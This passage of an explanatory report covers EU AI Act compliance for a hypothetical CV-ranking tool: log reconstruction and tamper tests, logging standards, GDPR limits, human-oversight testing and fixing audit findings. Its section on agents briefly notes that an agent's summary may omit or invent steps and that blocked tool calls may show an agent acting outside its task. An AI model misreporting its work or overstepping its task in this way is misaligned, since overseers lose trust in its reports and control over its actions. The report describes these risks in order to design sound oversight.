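In a reconstruction test, someone who was not present tries to work out what happened from the logs. The company has no customers before release, so its staff first use a separate copy of the tool for two weeks on test vacancies. An observer lists every ranking and saves a picture of the result. The test then has four steps:

1. The auditor picks 20 rankings at random from the observer's list. Picking them from the log would miss any ranking that the tool failed to log.
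2. A colleague who has not seen the trial receives only the logs. For each ranking, she writes down the version, the settings, the applicants, their order and what the recruiter did.
3. The auditor compares her account with the observer's record.
4. The auditor records each ranking that she could not rebuild, and the reason.

The results might look like this:

| Rankings | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
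| 13 | Rebuilt in full | |
| 3 | Model version unknown | The tool logged "latest" instead of the supplier's version number |
| 2 | Recruiter's action unknown | The recruiter exported the list and worked in a spreadsheet |
| 1 | Settings unknown | The entry referred to a settings file that someone later overwrote |
| 1 | No entry | The log storage was full for 40 minutes, and the tool kept ranking |

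The company can correct most of these failures, and the auditor should then repeat the test on new rankings. The company can't log what a recruiter does in a spreadsheet, but it can log the export and warn employers that the log ends there.

Even if the colleague rebuilt all 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The test is good at finding common failures and their causes, but finding rare gaps requires an automatic check of every ranking.

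The auditor can also recalculate a few rankings. Repeating the whole process may be impossible, because a language model's output is partly random and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. But if the company stored the information the model extracted from each CV, the auditor can run it through the archived scoring component and compare the results with the logged scores. A difference means that the log is wrong, that another version produced the ranking, or that the scoring has an undocumented random element.

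### Tampering, clock errors and missing entries

A log that an engineer can edit without detection is weak evidence of what happened. Buscemi and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among their controls. The auditor can test this control by changing one entry in a copy of the log, deleting another and swapping the order of two others, then running the company's integrity check.

One common way to detect changes to a log is to store in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an entry breaks the chain from that point on. However, someone can still delete the most recent entries without breaking the chain, and an administrator with full access can edit the log and rebuild the whole chain. The company can detect both if it regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a system that the administrator does not control.

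Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. If the scoring server's clock is 90 seconds ahead of the web server's, the log may show a recruiter rejecting an applicant before the tool scored her. To test for this, the auditor can trigger an event that both servers log, then compare the two times. The auditor also needs to check that times are logged with a time zone. When the clocks go back in October, the hour from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. happens twice, so a log in local time without a time zone can't show which of two events in that hour came first.

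To find missing entries, the auditor compares the number of inputs with the number of logged outcomes. If an employer uploaded 3,000 CVs, the log should contain 3,000 outcomes, including those marked "not scored". CEN's draft supports this approach because it defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a CV that the tool received but never scored counts as an event.

The auditor should also fill the log storage on purpose and watch what the tool does. It could stop ranking, or keep ranking and warn the company. The worst outcome is that it keeps ranking without a record or a warning, as it did for 40 minutes in the trial.

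### What ISO/IEC 24970 proposes

ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard on logging in AI systems. In the November 2025 draft, which CEN circulated in Europe, a typical log entry has a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the recorded data and a level of severity. The draft groups the triggers for logging into three kinds:

- **Operation**, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests.
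- **Automated monitoring**, such as signs of an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual change in the model's performance.
- **Human oversight**, such as a person intervening.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft also covers how the system handled an error. For example, if the licensed model fails to respond, the ranking tool would log the failed request, each retry, any switch to a backup and whether it notified the recruiter.

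The draft is useful to an auditor mainly because it requires the provider to justify, in its technical documentation, which events it logs, how accurate the timestamps are and what it leaves out for privacy. The provider must also specify what happens when the log's memory is full. According to the draft, nobody can fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, and logging can slow the system down. The provider should therefore expect to revise its list of events after release.

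Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, while the draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, contains the annex needed for a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Neither standard appears to be final. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication, and the catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still gives that status. CEN's consultation on prEN 18229-1 was due to close on 27 July 2026. Some requirements in prEN 18229-1 refer to ISO/IEC 24970, but CEN plans to publish the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027, two weeks after prEN 18229-1.

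### Logs and data protection

A complete log of the ranking tool would hold details of thousands of people who did not get the job. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary (storage limitation). Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves these rules in force, so the duty to log doesn't permit the company to log everything.

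The company can reduce the amount of personal data in several ways, but each makes the log less useful.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use applicant numbers, and store the key to the names separately | Most people who read the log can't identify applicants | An investigator needs access to the key |
| Log a reference to the CV and its fingerprint, without the text | The log contains no second copy of the CV | Nobody can rebuild the ranking after the employer deletes the CV |
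| Log only the information that the scoring component received | The log leaves out photographs, addresses and hobbies | Nobody can check how the model extracted the information |
| Delete entries about individuals first, and keep totals for longer | The company can still see trends | Nobody can explain an individual ranking afterwards |

The ranking tool's log could sensibly combine applicant numbers with the information that the scoring component received. The company can then rebuild the scoring without the CV, and agree with employers how long they will keep the CVs. Entries with applicant numbers are still personal data for anyone who can obtain the key.

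It is less clear how the six-month minimum fits with the GDPR, because Article 19 makes an exception where data protection law provides otherwise. The exception could be read widely, so that the general principle of storage limitation could justify deleting logs earlier, or narrowly, so that only a specific rule could. The narrow reading is safer, since the GDPR allows companies to process data they need to meet a legal obligation and exempts such data from its right to erasure. A company worried about privacy should therefore log less data before it considers deleting logs early. To keep entries longer than six months, it needs a reason tied to the tool's purpose, such as the time applicants have to bring a discrimination claim.

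The log also contains data about recruiters. An employer could use the "recruiter's action" field to measure how fast each recruiter works, rather than to trace the tool. Access rules help limit such use. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft says an organisation should decide who may read, write or delete logs, and should give outsiders access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them once they are no longer needed.

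Personal data can also reach a log by accident. A recruiter who can type a reason for rejecting someone may write "pregnant", which a fixed list of reasons prevents. An error message may include part of the CV that caused the error. To check for this, the auditor uploads a damaged CV from an invented applicant with an unusual name, then searches every log and backup for that name. Buscemi and colleagues also suggest checking the retention and deletion policies against the GDPR. To test deletion, the auditor can set a short retention period on the test copy and search for the name again after it ends.

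### Agents that call many tools

Suppose the company later replaces the ranking tool with an AI agent. For one vacancy, the agent reads 3,000 CVs, looks up 400 diplomas in an official register, ranks the applicants and emails 20 of them. A single log entry with the final ranking would not show that the register was offline for ten minutes and that the agent treated 35 diplomas as invalid.

Ganglani (2026), in *EU AI Act Compliance for AI Agents [2026 Minimal Pack]*, suggests logging who started each run, which tools the agent called and who approved the calls. This is advice from a software blog, so it is a practical starting point and not evidence that such logs are sufficient. Neither draft standard has a separate clause on agents, but ISO/IEC 24970 requires links between related events where needed to manage risk, and it mentions handovers of decisions between AI systems as something to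 log.

In practice, every entry needs the number of the run and of the step that caused it, so that an investigator can trace an email back to the ranking, and the ranking back to the failed lookup. The log should include the register's response as well as the agent's query, because the same query may return a different result a week later. It should also include blocked calls, which may be the first sign that the agent is attempting something outside its task.

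The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. An agent's summary of its work is weaker evidence, because a language model can leave out a step or describe one that never happened. If three agents share the account "hr-service", the log can't show which of them sent an email.

The auditor can check an agent's log against records that the agent does not produce. If the mail server shows 20 emails from the agent and the agent's log shows 19, the log is missing one action. The auditor should check the log against the register's records in the same way, including failed calls.

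Agents also make data minimisation harder, because each step may log a copy of the material it works on. If five steps each log the full text of 3,000 CVs, the company holds 15,000 copies of applicants' personal data for at least six months. It can avoid this by storing each CV once and logging only a reference to it at every step.

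## How is human oversight designed and tested?

The ranking tool's log can show that a recruiter rejected 181 applicants without opening their CVs, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake if she had opened them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

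Human oversight has to be effective, so having a person present isn't enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the forms of human involvement in AI, contrasts Article 14 of the AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. On its wording, Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether the oversight works. For example, a recruiter who clicks "confirm" 200 times an hour takes part in every decision but oversees very little.

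### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples and tests below are suggestions for the ranking tool.

| Ability | Example for a recruiter | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the tool is less accurate on translated CVs | Show her a ranking in which every applicant has the same score, and see whether she reports it |
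| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | She checks the CV before she accepts a low ranking | Plant errors among correct results |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 72 is not a 72% chance of doing the job well | Ask her to explain three scores in her own words |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves an applicant up, or restores one she has rejected | Check that her change survives when the tool ranks the applicants again |
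| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | She stops a ranking halfway through | Check that no rejection emails go out after she presses "stop" |

The actions in point (d) need different functions. A recruiter disregards the ranking if she reads the CVs in order of arrival, and overrides it if she puts them in her own order. To reverse a result, she has to undo something that has already taken effect, which is difficult once a rejection email has gone out. The company could hold rejection emails for 24 hours to give her time to change her mind.

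CEN's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover overload and how quickly an overseer must react. The German consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

Under Article 14(5), two people must separately confirm a remote biometric match, and both need the necessary competence, training and authority. The log must record their names.

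Having reviewers work separately matters more than how many there are. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, both will confirm about one false match in 100. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and nearly always agrees, the rate stays close to one in ten. An auditor should therefore check that the screen hides the first answer. The auditor should also test both reviewers on known false matches, because even reviewers who work separately can make the same mistake, for example when a blurred photograph misleads them both.

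The exemption for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities applies only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. A provider that sells to police forces in several countries may therefore need a version that enforces the check.

The ranking tool doesn't need two reviewers, and a second one would not necessarily help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework and a template for documenting oversight. It applies the template to hiring and identifies a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. If an employer assigns two recruiters, the instructions should specify what each one checks.

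### What the instructions for use must contain

A recruiter can't correct for a weakness she doesn't know about. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information".

According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the instructions must cover the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. They must also describe the risks of foreseeable misuse and the oversight measures. Where relevant, they must include performance for particular groups, requirements for the input data, and help with interpreting the output. They must also list changes the provider planned at the initial assessment, so that a recruiter, for example, can learn that an update may alter the scores.

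Instructions are hard to make both concise and complete, so the company could write one page for recruiters and a longer reference for the employer's administrators. To test the page, an auditor can give it to six recruiters who have never seen the tool and ask what they would do with a translated CV ranked 60th. If four of them would reject the applicant without reading the CV, the instructions have failed, even if the right advice is on page 31 of the reference.

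### Which measures belong in the tool, and which can the employer carry out?

Under Article 14(3), the provider must identify human oversight measures before release. The provider can build them into the system, when technically feasible, or assign them to the deployer. "Ensure appropriate human oversight" is not a measure, because a deployer who reads it does not learn what to do.

| Risk | Built into the ranking tool | Left to the employer |
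|---|---|---|
| Recruiters never read low-ranked CVs | The tool adds ten randomly chosen low-ranked CVs to each reading list, without marking them | A recruiter reads the CVs of all applicants who hold the required licence |
| Recruiters adopt the score as their own view | The tool hides the score until the recruiter has recorded her opinion | A manager compares a sample of decisions with the CVs |
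| Recruiters don't know when to override | The tool marks facts that it extracted with low confidence | The employer trains recruiters on examples of wrong rankings |
| Recruiters have too little time | The tool shows how many CVs nobody has opened | The employer sets aside the reading time stated in the instructions |

Article 14(3) does not rank the two kinds of measure, but Article 9(5) puts reducing risks through design ahead of information and training. A company that leaves all the measures to the employer therefore needs to explain why it could not build more into the tool. CEN's draft has one clause on the conditions for measures that deployers carry out and another on limits to the remaining risk.

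The auditor should also check whether the employer can do its part of the oversight. Reading 3,000 CVs at one minute each takes 50 hours. If employers typically allow two hours for the task, a recruiter has 2.4 seconds per CV, and an instruction to "review each application carefully" will not reduce any risk.

### Automation bias and the experiments on it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too heavily. An overseer may accept wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency, but awareness does not guarantee that they will resist it.

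Automation bias also affects experts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure covers only their errors, so it does not measure how often the AI misled them across all their diagnoses.

Two larger experiments dealt with hiring. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers, as a stand-in for job performance, and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models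 to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left out both.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, working alone, with a fair AI or with a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

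The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. For an auditor, this means overseers can let an AI's bias through and also override good advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of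 fairness.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, found that people followed an AI much more closely. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and got usable data from 528. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. A simulated AI made recommendations, and the researchers controlled its racial preferences.

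Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral recommendations. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices closely matched the AI's bias, with no statistically significant difference. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Some participants rated the recommendations as poor, but their choices still shifted. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no clear difference.

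The participants were not professional recruiters, and the task made it easy to follow the AI. If four candidates are equally good, a recommendation can serve as a tie-breaker because nothing in the CVs contradicts it. The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice can bias human decisions, but it does not show how often a recruiter would miss a definite mistake, such as a nursing licence that the tool overlooked.

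Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations before they chose. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. A company should test the effect of a short awareness exercise before relying on it.

There is also evidence that oversight can reduce an AI system's bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, an AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness. The score rose to 0.791 when recruiters chose from those recommendations, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched manually, without the AI.

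These results differ too much for a company to apply any of their detection rates to its own tool, so it has to test that tool with the kind of people who will use it.

### How a planted-error test works

In a planted-error test, typical users work through realistic cases, some of which contain deliberate mistakes by the system. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode for these tests. The mode should work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm a real applicant. AESIA expects deployers to run such tests before they start using the system, and again as training. The auditor should run the test first, because a provider that waits for its customers to do so would learn of a weakness only after the sale.

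CEN's draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias. By contrast, Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks under human oversight and class them all as controls, so a company could complete the list without measuring whether a recruiter notices a mistake.

For the ranking tool, the test might run as follows:

1. **Users.** The auditor recruits 20 people who do the same work as the expected customers' recruiters and had no part in developing the tool. Chance decides which ten of them use it.
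2. **Cases.** Each of those ten receives 50 invented applications with the tool's decision to shortlist or not. Four of the decisions are wrong.
3. **Errors.** Each error has a clear right answer and resembles a mistake from the accuracy tests, such as a misread diploma.
4. **Conditions.** The recruiters use the normal screen and instructions and have a normal deadline. They do not know how many errors there are.
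5. **Comparison.** The other ten recruiters judge the same applications without seeing the tool's decisions.

The auditor measures how many of the system's errors the recruiters catch, how many correct decisions they override, and how long they take. The number of errors caught would be misleading on its own, because a recruiter who overrode every decision would catch every error. Time matters because recruiters given a whole afternoon for the test may perform far better than they would on an ordinary working day.

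### When recruiters catch 12 of 40 errors

In this hypothetical example, the company sets a pass mark of 32 out of 40 before the test, because it assumed in its risk file that recruiters would correct 80% of wrong decisions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 23 of 460 (5%) |
| Median time per application | 35 seconds |
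| The same 40 applications judged correctly without the tool | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Planted errors for which the recruiter opened the CV | 19 of 40 |

The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 18% to 45%. It should probably be somewhat wider, because each recruiter judged four of the errors and a careless recruiter could miss all four. Even so, the detection rate is far below 80%.

Recruiters without the tool judged 75% of the same applications correctly, so most of the missed errors were not too difficult to spot. Recruiters who saw the tool's wrong decision were much less likely to reach the right one, which is consistent with automation bias. The last row of the table suggests how this happened. Recruiters caught 12 of the 19 errors where they opened the CV, and none of the 21 where they didn't. The main weakness is therefore that the tool lets recruiters accept a decision without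 looking at the CV.

The wrongful overrides make the result worse. The tool alone was wrong on 40 of the 500 applications. The recruiters corrected 12 of those decisions but spoiled 23 correct ones, which left 51 wrong decisions. At these rates, oversight reduces the total number of errors only if the tool is wrong more than one time in seven:

0.30 × *e* = 0.05 × (1 − *e*), so *e* = 0.05 ÷ 0.35 = 0.14

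Here *e* is the tool's error rate. The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant usually does more harm than shortlisting an unsuitable one. The auditor should therefore count overrides that wrongly reject an applicant separately from those that wrongly shortlist one.

The finding might read:

In the test of 8 December 2027 on version 2.3, ten recruiters caught 12 of 40 planted errors (30%; 95% interval: 18% to 45%), below the pass mark of 32. The risk file relies on recruiters to correct wrong decisions. The evidence does not show that people can oversee the tool effectively, as Article 14(1) requires.

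The finding also affects the risk file. If the tool wrongly excluded 1,000 applicants a year, 700 of them would remain excluded after a recruiter's review at the measured rate, rather than the 200 the company expected. The company must therefore reassess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

If the recruiters had only just passed, by catching 32 of the 40 errors, the confidence interval would have run from about 65% to 90%. A test of this size can therefore reveal weak oversight but can't confirm a catch rate of 80%. Recruiters may also be more alert in a test than at work, where errors can be rarer and nobody is watching them.

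The Act does not set a minimum detection rate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* attributes the difficulty of setting one partly to the lack of an objective answer to what is "safe enough". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) mention future guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but until those are published, the company has to justify its own figure.

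### Does oversight only shift the blame?

Critics object that oversight rules can make people responsible for failures they had no real chance of preventing. The paper *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker. A recruiter with two hours for 3,000 applications is in this position. If the tool wrongly rejects a qualified nurse, the employer can say that a person approved the decision.

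Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. People are also bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. But the researchers argue that oversight can work if the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. The overseer must also be able to intervene, and the intervention must be practical in the time available.

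*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to meet similar conditions in practice. Overseers should know that they may override the system, train on cases it is known to get wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they make a decision. Overriding should not harm their careers. The employer controls several of these conditions, including staffing and training, but the provider can test whether the tool works with the staffing its instructions assume.

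This reply holds only for oversight that passes such a test. If recruiters still catch only 30% of the errors after a redesign, the company can't count their review as a safeguard. It has to reduce the risk in the tool itself or narrow the tool's intended purpose.

Even a well-trained reviewer can't detect some problems by looking at individual cases. A recruiter who handles one vacancy can't see that the tool shortlists 20% of group A and 16% of group B across all vacancies. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over many cases and can have the system changed. The company could give each employer a monthly report of the ranking tool's shortlisting rates by group, if it can lawfully obtain the group data, and name someone at the company to contact if a gap appears.

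## How are audit findings fixed, and when may the system be released?

The company has several audit findings to fix. In the planted-error test, recruiters missed 28 of the tool's 40 mistakes. In the first bias test, the tool shortlisted 20% of group A and 16% of group B. In the earlier example, the types of job people applied for explained that difference, but suppose instead that group B does worse within every type of job.

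### Writing and grading a finding

A finding names the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. For the shortlisting rates, the auditor might write:

Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require the company to look for bias and mitigate it. Its test plan allows a measured gap in shortlisting rates of at most 2 percentage points between groups A and B, and the upper end of the 95% interval must be below 4 points. On 20 January 2028, version 2.3 shortlisted 500 of 2,500 applicants in group A and 240 of 1,500 in group B. The measured gap is 4 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.4), and the company has not mitigated it.

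The auditor leaves out the remedy on purpose. If she wrote "remove employment dates", the engineers could close the finding by removing the dates, even if the gap stayed the same.

Many auditors grade findings as major or minor. These grades come from certification audits of management systems, where a nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The AI Act uses neither term, so the company has to define them itself. It might call a finding major if the problem could harm applicants or makes other evidence unreliable.

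| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested or approved the version intended for sale | Major | The test results belong to a different version |
| The shortlisting gap is 4 points | Major | Applicants in group B may lose interviews |
| Recruiters caught 12 of 40 planted errors | Major | The risk file relies on recruiters to correct mistakes |
| The log gives the model version as "latest" in 3 of 20 rankings | Minor | The supplier's change notices show which version was running |

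A certification body can issue an ISO certificate while minor findings are open, if it accepts the company's plan for fixing them. The AI Act has no such arrangement. In its signed declaration, the company states that the tool meets the requirements, so even a minor finding blocks the release if it leaves a requirement unmet. A finding's grade only determines how urgently the company acts and who has to approve the fix.

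CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a clause on nonconformities, so a company that follows the standard should handle audit findings under its procedure for nonconformities.

### Containing the problem and finding its cause

Containment limits the harm while the engineers look for the cause. The company blocks the release of version 2.3 and tells any pilot customer not to use that version's rankings for real decisions.

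The engineers then compare applicants who were in work when they applied with those on a career break:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 494 of 2,300 (21.5%) | 226 of 1,050 (21.5%) |
| On a career break | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 14 of 450 (3.1%) |
| All applicants | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 240 of 1,500 (16%) |

The tool treats the two groups alike once career breaks are taken into account. That doesn't excuse the gap, because the penalty for a break, unlike competition for a job, comes from the tool itself and falls mainly on group B.

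The company thought it had already removed this penalty. Its engineers had deleted gaps between jobs from the scoring data, and version 2.3 had passed a test on 500 pairs of CVs with and without parental leave. But the scoring component still received the number of months since the applicant's last job, so it could still penalize applicants whose break hadn't ended. The test missed this because every leave in the test pairs had already ended.

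To confirm the cause, the engineers train a copy of the component without that field and check whether the gap shrinks. For comparison, they train another copy without an unrelated field, because retraining alone can change the results. They also check whether the component can still infer a break from other information, such as the end date of the last job.

The company needs to correct its procedure as well as its code. From now on, its test pairs must include people who are on a break when they apply. Otherwise the next version could bring back the penalty and still pass the test.

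### Does a gap of one point mean the bias is gone?

The engineers remove the field and build version 2.4. They test it on 4,000 fresh applications, because they used the old ones to find the cause and a good result on those would be less convincing. Version 2.4 shortlists 500 of 2,500 applicants in group A (20%) and 285 of 1,500 in group B (19%). The gap is one point, with a standard error of:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 2,500 + 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 1,500) = 0.0129, or 1.29 points

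The 95% interval extends 2.5 points on either side of the measured gap, from about −1.5 to 3.5. A negative gap would mean the tool shortlisted group B at a higher rate. Version 2.4 passes because the measured gap is below 2 points and the interval's upper end is below 4.

The result is consistent with equal treatment, but also with a gap of three points, nearly as large as the original one. The company would need about 26,000 applications to show that a true gap of one point is below two. The gap could also be larger in one type of job than it is overall.

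The two tests do not even prove that the fix worked. The measured gap fell by three points, but both measurements are uncertain, and the interval for the fall runs from about −0.5 to 6.5. The company can get a clearer answer by running both versions on the same fresh applications:

| | Version 2.3 | Gained a place | Lost a place | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 528 | 42 | 70 | 500 |
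| Group B | 257 | 75 | 47 | 285 |

In this comparison, differences between the two samples no longer matter. The gap falls from 4 points to 1, and the interval for the fall is about 1.3 to 4.6 points. This is good evidence that the change reduced the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is now zero.

### Why accuracy needs a new test

The fix replaced 117 people on the shortlist, so the accuracy figures for version 2.3 no longer apply to the product. The deleted field may also have held useful information, for example that a nurse has not practised for ten years.

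Suppose version 2.4 agrees with the panel of recruiters on 871 of 1,000 new applications, or 87%, compared with 88% before. The difference is well within the margin of error. Even a larger fall would not necessarily mean the tool had got worse, because the recruiters may themselves mark applicants down for career breaks. The auditor should read the applications on which the tool and the panel disagree before deciding which was wrong.

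The company must also repeat the parental-leave test and any other test that the change could affect. It does not need to repeat the server-clock test. It should record why it skipped each test so that the auditor can challenge the reason.

### Updating the files and closing the finding

The company updates its records before anyone closes the finding:

- The risk file gets a new row for current career breaks, with the measure, the pass mark, the result and the remaining uncertainty.
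- The technical file describes version 2.4, the deleted field and the new tests.
- The instructions give the new accuracy figure in place of the old 88%.
- The monitoring plan includes a check on whether the gap returns.

Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should close the finding. The Act doesn't require this, but people tend to overlook weaknesses in their own solutions. The reviewer also shouldn't be the manager who promised customers a launch date. She checks that the digital fingerprint of version 2.4 matches the one in the test report, reruns the test and confirms that the new test pairs are in use. A very small company could ask a consultant to do this.

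Management can accept a remaining risk, such as the possibility of a small gap, if it gives its reasons under Article 9, but it can't accept an unmet requirement this way. Without an automatic log, for example, the tool doesn't comply with Article 12, even if a manager signs off on it.

The oversight finding needs its own fix and retest. If the company changes the screen so that recruiters must open a CV before rejecting the applicant, new recruiters have to take the planted-error test on that version.

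### When can a notified body refuse or withdraw a certificate?

The ranking tool goes through internal control and needs no certificate, but the shop system that infers customers' moods needs one from a notified body. If the system does not meet every requirement in Articles 8 to 15, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons.

According to the European Commission's text of Annex VII, if the refusal concerns the training data, the company must retrain the model, and the notified body must also explain specifically what was wrong with the data. If only the test data are too limited, the text does not require retraining, so the company could collect better test data and keep its model.

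A company can also lose a certificate after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The company can prevent this by correcting the system by a deadline the notified body sets. For example, the notified body could restrict the certificate to fixed cameras if the system fails only on mobile phones.

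The company must be able to appeal, but Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it takes or whether the decision is suspended in the meantime, so a company should ask about the procedure before it chooses a notified body. An appeal makes sense if the assessors tested the wrong version or misread a requirement. If they correctly found a problem with the training data, retraining the system will probably be quicker than appealing.

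Article 45 requires notified bodies to report refusals, restrictions, suspensions and withdrawals to the authority that designated them, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* sets out. They must also inform other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a company to take a refused system to another one without fixing it.

### The release steps

After the reviewer closes the findings, the company completes the three internal control checks on version 2.4. It can then take the formal steps.

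Article 47 of the AI Act requires the company to translate the declaration of conformity into a language that the authorities in each country of sale can easily understand, so a company selling in Germany and Poland would probably need German and Polish versions. If the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the tool, one declaration must cover both laws.

*Annex V* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the EU declaration of conformity must contain, including a reference that identifies the system, the standards applied, and the name and function of the person who signs. If the system processes personal data, the company must also state that the system complies with data protection law. An audit limited to Articles 9 to 15 doesn't support that statement, so the signer needs separate evidence.

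For software supplied digitally, the company can use a digital CE marking if people can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. A notified body's number appears beside the mark only if one took part in the assessment, so the company should not put a consultant's name or logo where a buyer could mistake it for that number. The July 2026 amendment did not change Articles 48 and 49, on marking and registration, which are in the copy of the original Act kept by ETO, a Georgetown University project.

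Before release, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database. Its entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The database is largely public, so a rejected applicant could look up how accurate the tool is on translated CVs. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register at the national level instead.

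The company must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration for ten years after it puts the tool on the market. If it releases version 2.4 on 15 March 2028, it must keep them until March 2038. It should also keep the test scripts and the software needed to open the files, so that an inspector can still read the test reports.

*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), which uses the old application dates, lists an exception for urgent cases. Article 46 lets an authority permit a system's release before the assessment is complete for reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but not to meet a launch date for hiring software.

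### Which later changes require a new assessment?

A substantial modification is a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The change from version 2.3 to 2.4 was not a substantial modification, because version 2.3 never went on sale. According to the European Commission's text of Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only the current customer keeps using it.

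*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses changes to a tool that ranks job candidates. The paper is part of a series from the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr considers the first change below likely to be substantial but leaves the other four open, so the answers for those four are this report's interpretation of the definition.

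| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employer also uses the tool for promotions, and adds performance reviews and video analysis | Likely | It changes the purpose, the data and the functions |
| An employer extends the tool from one kind of job to all its vacancies | Probably, if the assessment covered only the first kind | Nobody has tested the tool on the other jobs |
| The tool is retrained on the latest 12 months of applications | No, if planned and within the set limits | The assessment already covered the change |
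| An employer changes the scoring weights in the settings | No, if the provider tested the permitted range | The setting is part of the assessed product |
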